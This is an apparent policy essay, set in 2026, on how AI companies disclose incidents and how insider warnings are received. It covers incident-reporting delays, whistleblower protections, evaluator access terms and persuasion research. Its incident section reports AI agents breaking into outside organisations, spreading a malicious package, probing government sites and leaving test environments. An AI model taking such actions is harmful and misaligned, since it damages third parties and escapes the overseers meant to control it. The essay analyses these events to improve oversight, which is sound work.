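$$t = \frac{(1-p)\times\frac{1}{2} + pt\times\frac{t}{2}}{(1-p) + pt}$$

A company that never ran the test has an average score of ½, and one hiding a result has an average of $t/2$. The formula weights these averages by how often each kind of company stays silent. If $p$ is 0.5, $t$ is about 0.41, so a company that ran the test can hide the worst 41% of results. If $p$ is 0.9, it can hide the worst 24%. If customers are certain that it ran the test, it can hide almost nothing.

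If companies had to announce their tests before running them, many of the results would come out. Drug companies in the United States already have to register most clinical trials in a public database, which makes a missing result conspicuous. However, an AI company could respond to such a rule by running fewer tests, so some tests whose results would have been hidden might never be run. Governments could prevent this by requiring some tests. They could also protect companies that promptly report a problem from some of the legal consequences, as American law does for banks that report suspicious transactions. Strauss and colleagues recommend this kind of protection for companies that share data on how their products behave.

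The model assumes that customers are attentive and understand the score. In practice, many would not notice a missing test, which makes it even easier for companies to stay silent.

### How quickly companies reported the incidents of 2026

Incidents test disclosure better than research papers do, because incidents have dates. In 2026, several companies' AI systems attacked or tried to enter computers belonging to others. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), and September reports by Reuters and the Associated Press. Common Dreams mentions the incidents at Google and Meta but doesn't date them.

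| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth hacking incident | Unclear | Unclear | Early September | Anthropic |
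| OpenAI's agents probed US government sites | Summer | Unclear | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| Models at Google and Meta left test environments and targeted real systems | 2026 | Unclear | 2026 | Unclear, though both companies reported incidents |

OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public a day later. By then Hugging Face had already announced the attack. The delay was mostly a failure to notice, which is worrying because a company that monitors its agents badly can truthfully claim that it disclosed every incident as soon as it learned of it.

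Anthropic's first disclosure came at least three months after the earliest incident it described. The models had broken into real organisations during security tests that staff had set up incorrectly, and a malicious software package that one model created had run on 15 systems. Anthropic made the announcement nine days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's trouble may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records and report what it found almost at once. Or Anthropic may have known for weeks and found it easier to speak after a competitor had. Knowing when Anthropic first suspected a break-in would help to decide between these explanations.

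A company may have legitimate reasons to wait. If it speaks before it has investigated, it may blame the wrong system or understate the damage. If the agents got in through an unknown software flaw, an early announcement could help criminals use it before anyone has fixed it. For this reason, security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. The victim may also want time to protect its customers, or the police may ask everyone to keep quiet.

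These reasons justify withholding some facts for longer than others. A company may have to withhold details of an unrepaired flaw for months, but it usually needs to tell the victim immediately. It can also say that an incident happened before it can explain why. OpenAI did roughly this with Hugging Face. It acknowledged the attack on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published outside investigations. The need to investigate justified delaying the full account by five weeks, but it wouldn't have justified hiding the attack for that long.

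A company that wanted to hide incidents would tend to disclose them only when a victim or journalist was about to. Hugging Face had already announced the July attack, so OpenAI's admission reveals little about whether it would have disclosed the attack otherwise. Anthropic was the first to disclose its own incidents, which counts in its favour, although it may have expected the victims to find out. OpenAI also disclosed the attempts on government sites, but nobody can tell how long it waited without knowing when it learned of them.

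The table can include only disclosed incidents, so it makes the companies look more open than they are. Common Dreams reports that OpenAI and other AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, including attempts to escape test environments and hijack websites. Most may be harmless, such as an agent trying a blocked address once. But if there were 20,000 incidents and one in a thousand was serious, that would be 20 serious incidents, several times as many as the table lists.

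California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The law defines these incidents mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the break-ins of 2026 may not qualify. Because the deadline starts when the company discovers an incident, it also gives the company no reason to discover incidents sooner. A better rule would cover any unauthorised entry into an outside system and require the company to report when it happened, when staff first suspected it and when they told the victim. Regulators could then distinguish a company that took three months to notice a break-in from one that noticed at once and said nothing. They would still need a way to check these dates, such as access to the company's logs or to the staff who handled the incident. Outside investigators also depend on such staff,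 as METR did on Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI later dismissed.

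## What happens to warnings once they are made

Insiders' warnings in 2026 led to quick replies and some changes in company practice, but few binding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic let in outside evaluators, and Anthropic delayed training a model. The US government refused to slow AI development and instead made a voluntary agreement with the companies.

An audience can believe a warning, reply to it or act on it, and can do any of these without the others. For example, a company might hire an auditor to calm its investors without believing that its models are dangerous.

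### Attention without action

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew more attention than any other insider warning. Axios reported that it had 142 million views on X within about a day and a half. Members of Congress from both parties responded. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a briefing for senators, and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch. Senator Ted Cruz, one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China in the AI race, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

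The number of views is weak evidence that people believed the warning, since people also watch and share what they think is nonsense. Some of the replies are weak evidence too. Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence, so Coxon gave him an occasion to repeat that view. Cruz's reply is better evidence that the warning persuaded someone, because it didn't fit well with his usual position, but it didn't commit him to anything.

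Companies can also use a warning for their own purposes. Coxon wanted a pause, but the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the companies saw his post as a chance to highlight their safety efforts and present themselves as cautious leaders, just when they needed fresh capital. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years.

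### The four demands of 2024

The signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter made four demands of AI companies, and outsiders can partly check whether the companies have met them. At the time, Juliette Powell, who teaches AI ethics at New York University and studies employee protests, told TechRepublic that such letters achieve little without public support. She thought the companies were very unlikely to accept and enforce the demands.

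| Demand | Practice by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks | OpenAI promised not to enforce its exit terms. Google dropped the lifetime ban from new contracts but left existing ones unchanged. | Partly met |
| An anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | The leading companies have internal channels of uneven quality. | Partly met |
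| Support for open criticism | Staff signed a public letter in large numbers. Three dismissed OpenAI researchers say their colleagues now have reason to fear speaking. | Disputed |
| No retaliation against people who go public after other channels fail | No frontier company is known to have promised this. | Apparently not met |

Powell was largely right about how change happens. OpenAI dropped its exit terms after journalists exposed them and before the letter appeared. Google changed its contracts for new hires only after Andreas Kirsch and a colleague went public, although Kirsch had complained internally weeks earlier.

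The best comparison of internal channels dates from November 2025, so it may miss later improvements. The Future of Life Institute gave the whistleblowing policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic average scores of 4.9, 4.8 and 4.7 out of 10. Meta scored 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The top three all received full marks for telling staff about their right to report to outside authorities. They differed most on whether everyone covered by the policy could easily read it, where OpenAI scored 10, Google 2 and Anthropic 0. Anthropic told the institute that it planned to share more of its policy soon. OpenAI's public policy is dated October 2024, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), so the company published it within months of the letter.

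The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October feared that its messages about their departure had discouraged open disagreement about safety, according to Scripps News. The company maintained that it had not dismissed them for speaking out. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to send it a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the episode showed the danger of letting companies regulate themselves, although the facts of the dismissals are still in dispute.

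The largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments before the summer of 2026 while their models grew more powerful, according to a Future of Life Institute finding reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic ranked first, with a C+. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited several companies with fuller safety frameworks but found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Its findings still suggest that two years of warnings from staff had not been enough to make the companies tighten their promises.

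### From the staff letter to the White House accord

*Pacing the Frontier* addressed its request to the US government, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. The government rejected the idea of slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Axios reported. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to the Associated Press.

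These replies call for different answers. Convincing test results might persuade someone who thinks the danger is invented. They would not answer Bessent's objection, because someone can believe that AI is dangerous and still fear that China would ignore a pause. But the signatories had asked for an international effort with tools to verify and control the pace of development. If those tools worked, they would meet his objection, so he was mainly answering a proposal for America to stop alone.

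On 12 September, the day Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Altman pledged that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On the same occasion, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

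The accord's signatories agreed to deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but they will find it harder to judge the auditor's quality, particularly since the company chooses the auditor and can presumably replace it.

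The accord covers oversight within each company, which was the first step in Amodei's plan. The staff had asked for controls on the pace of development, which the announced milestones do not provide. Even the part the government took up may owe less to the warnings than their timing suggests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) places Altman's pledge after the revelations about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's commitment. The attack might have led to some kind of audit agreement without any essay. Amodei's proposal probably influenced the form of the response more, because it gave companies and officials something ready to adopt.

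### Evaluators inside the companies

In October, Anthropic began to give METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to see evidence it can't safely publish, and to publish their own conclusions. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

The two companies' terms differ in ways that affect what the public will hear. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*) with Apollo's at OpenAI (NPR; Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

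| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six people for four months |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion |
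| Findings from conversations | No special restriction reported | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
| Saying that something is missing | METR can describe the removal and say whether it was justified | Apollo can explain how a removal or a refused confirmation limits its conclusions |

The rule on conversations matters most for voice. An engineer at OpenAI who isn't on the approved list and wants to tell Apollo about a problem must expect OpenAI to learn of it before the discussion gets far, so she gains little by going to Apollo instead of her manager. The Right to Warn letter asked for an anonymous route to an independent organisation, and this arrangement is nearly the reverse.

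Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said evaluators learn from interviews what they are missing. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

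Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for choosing capable partners when nobody was forcing it to, but that the terms clearly fall short of Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. If he is right, the accord, which was the weaker commitment, gave the company a convenient way to retreat from the pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR has more freedom, since it will set its own priorities when looking for misbehaviour within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

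Not all of Anthropic's evaluators are as free to publish as METR. The company sorts them into three tiers, and those in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need its permission to publish.

In November METR used this access to report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of its models. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close the companies are to recursive self-improvement, and some people in the field called for new rules. Amodei had written about the same acceleration in September, but METR's account was harder to dismiss as advertising because METR, unlike Anthropic, was not preparing to sell shares.

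### A delay and a draft law

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed training its next flagship model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the main stage of training will start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, because the company had decided to require better alignment and security first. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to areas such as safety and monitoring, and the company was moving more than 100 other employees.

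The delay is the costliest known step that either company has taken without an incident to explain it, so it is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings. The evidence is limited, though, because smaller-scale research continued, which will recover some of the lost time. Amodei also announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late for the news to reduce the $81.3 billion that the offering raised.

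Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, issued their own statement a few hours later, proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that both companies' leaders cited their recent decisions to hold models back. Amodei wanted a federal law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

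A draft law that Anthropic reportedly circulated would make it much harder for officials to stop the training of a dangerous model. According to Wiblin, who criticised a leaked text on 1 December, the Commerce Secretary would have to bring a detailed case to one federal court in Washington and prove that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. The judge would not have to defer to the government's experts, and any order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also override most of the main state AI laws, including those of California and New York.

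Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would be enough for an order. Anthropic has an understandable reason to want strong limits on official power, since the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused some military uses of its AI. The leaked text may also change before anyone introduces it. But if Wiblin's description is accurate, the company is warning of a catastrophe within months while proposing a law that would be slow to prevent one.

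### Who is believed

Experiments show that a warning's content and apparent motive both affect how people receive it, but these experiments provide little direct evidence about AI insiders. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) ran a field experiment with more than 7,000 US state legislators. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed each legislator a story about AI, expert information about it, or a more neutral message. They recorded who clicked on links or signed up for an online event. Stories worked about as well as expert information, and both worked better than the neutral message.

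Schiff and Schiff's experiment suggests that a former employee's personal account can interest a legislator as much as a technical report, even on a technical subject. However, it measured interest by clicks on a link, which don't show that a legislator believed a warning or would vote for a bill. The same think tank sent every email, so the experiment also can't show whether legislators would have paid more attention to an insider.

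A 1966 experiment by the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams did vary the speaker. They gave school students an interview in which either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal argued that courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more. People seem to trust a speaker more when his advice would hurt him.

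By this logic, an executive who calls his own product dangerous should be very convincing, as long as the audience thinks the warning is against his interests. Once people suspect that it helps him raise money or shape the rules, he is in the same position as the criminal who wants weaker courts. Someone who gave up shares or a job to speak should remain more convincing. This is an extrapolation from schoolchildren reading about crime, so it can't support a numerical estimate of the effect.

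*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the most direct test of an AI warning, a survey at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

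| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, and 61% of the whole group did not change theirs at all. The apparent reversal among experts comes from just two people, who both moved down. If experts who change their minds were equally likely to move up or down, there would be a one in four chance of both moving down.

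The audience had chosen to attend, and its average estimate was already 50.5% beforehand and rose to 56.9%. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study, which had no comparison group and no follow-up weeks later to see whether the change lasted. Soares works outside the companies, so the result can't show how persuasive an insider would have been.

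None of these three studies isolates the effect of insider status. Researchers could test this by showing people the same specific warning and randomly attributing it to a current employee, a former employee, a professor or the company itself. They would need to measure belief separately from willingness to act, since a former employee might seem more honest and the company better informed.

Polls suggest that the public was already uneasy about AI when insiders issued their warnings. In a July 2023 YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025.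 By October 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll reported by Scripps News.

Most of this concern predates the warnings of September 2026, so those warnings can't have created it. The poll questions also measure different things. A person may worry about AI because of jobs or electricity bills and give little thought to extinction. People can easily agree that a risk should be a priority when the pollster doesn't ask what they would give up to address it.

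Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, such as the military use of AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. This result is reassuring about public opinion, but Shoker may still be right about legislators and journalists, whose time is limited.

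### Why people discount sincere warnings

A sincere warning can still sound self-serving. Axios observed that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics see the warnings as either hypocrisy or marketing. People who know only the released products can't examine an unreleased model to find out who is right.

Earlier warnings add to the doubt. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use it for deception. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, so anyone who remembers the episode has a reason to doubt a company that calls its latest model too dangerous to release. However, later models did make convincing fake text easy to produce, so OpenAI had recognized a real problem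 early, even though it misjudged GPT-2.

Research on natural disasters suggests that false alarms sometimes lead to more deaths. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes and found that more people died where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) questioned coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found little sign that an unnecessary evacuation order made people ignore the next one. People can follow a hurricane on television for days and see how narrowly it missed them, whereas a tornado warning gives them minutes and little to check. Warnings about unreleased models are more like tornado warnings.

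Many alleged false alarms turn out not to have been false. The European Environment Agency's two-volume *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* collects case studies of hazards, such as asbestos, on which governments acted long after the first evidence of harm. For the second volume, published in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had regulated something harmless. They judged only four to be false alarms: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists had not settled the question.

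Hansen and Tickner judged four of 88 alleged false alarms to be false, but that is not the rate at which warnings in general are false. They started from critics' lists of overreactions, which leave out the many warnings that everyone ignored and forgot. They also had to use judgement to classify the cases, and both are sympathetic to precaution. Their work does support checking whether a past alarm was false before citing it as one.

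A warning that works can also look false afterwards. Suppose Anthropic trains its delayed model in January and the model behaves well. The extra six weeks of work may have made the model safe, or it may have been safe without them. Someone who assumes it was safe all along will trust Amodei's next warning less, even if the delay prevented a disaster.

*Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy, examines experts who correctly predicted disasters but failed to persuade the people in charge. One was Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who told the SEC for years that Bernard Madoff's investment returns were mathematically implausible. His warning was specific and the SEC had the power to check it, but the fraud did not collapse until 2008. A warning that can be checked is therefore not enough unless someone with authority and the right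 skills checks it.

In *Warnings*, Clarke and Eddy proposed judging a warning by its content, the person who gives it, the officials who receive it and the critics who reject it. They also described "initial occurrence syndrome", in which people dismiss a disaster because nothing like it has happened before. This applies well to AI, and the book includes a chapter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings. But Clarke and Eddy drew their lessons from experts who had turned out to be right. An expert who is wrong can be just as qualified, obsessive and unpopular, so their method is better at identifying warnings that deserve investigation than warnings that are true.

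### Whether being ignored silences people

Failure to act on one warning can discourage the next by making it seem pointless. In a 1980 US Merit Systems Protection Board survey of federal employees, those who had seen wrongdoing and not reported it most often said they thought nothing would be done. Fewer cited fear of reprisal.

Suppose an employee estimates her chance of success from the warnings she has heard about. She knows of five, one of which worked, so she gives her own a 20% chance. If stopping a dangerous release is worth $5 million to her, as in the earlier example, the expected benefit of speaking is $1 million. She then watches five more warnings fail, which lowers her estimate to 10% and the benefit to $500,000. If the next warning succeeds, her estimate rises to 18% (two in eleven) and the benefit to about $910,000, so one visible success nearly cancels five failures. Secrecy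 about results is therefore harmful, because a success she never hears about can't change her estimate.

The autumn of 2026 offers some evidence that people are more likely to speak up when earlier warnings are well received. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz credits Coxon with setting off a "preference cascade", a sudden shift of the kind Kuran studied. About a month after Coxon, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major launches, and publicly criticised the company's culture. He wrote that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues". But he did not say that Coxon's reception had persuaded him, and his main worries were about ordinary safety failures he had seen in his own work. The Hugging Face attack could also have led both men to leave.

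Robinson also admitted that a resignation like his had become "something of a cliché". Each departure may make the next one easier, but also less interesting to other people. Researchers who notice this have a reason to include details that earlier leavers mostly left out, such as the name of a model and the test it failed, though these details are also the most likely to get them sued.

Most of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied eventually took their concerns outside the organisation. If managers ignore an internal report, a cautious employee may give up, while a determined one may resign and speak publicly. The company then receives fewer warnings while it can still fix the problem, and the public hears them from people who no longer have access to its newest models.
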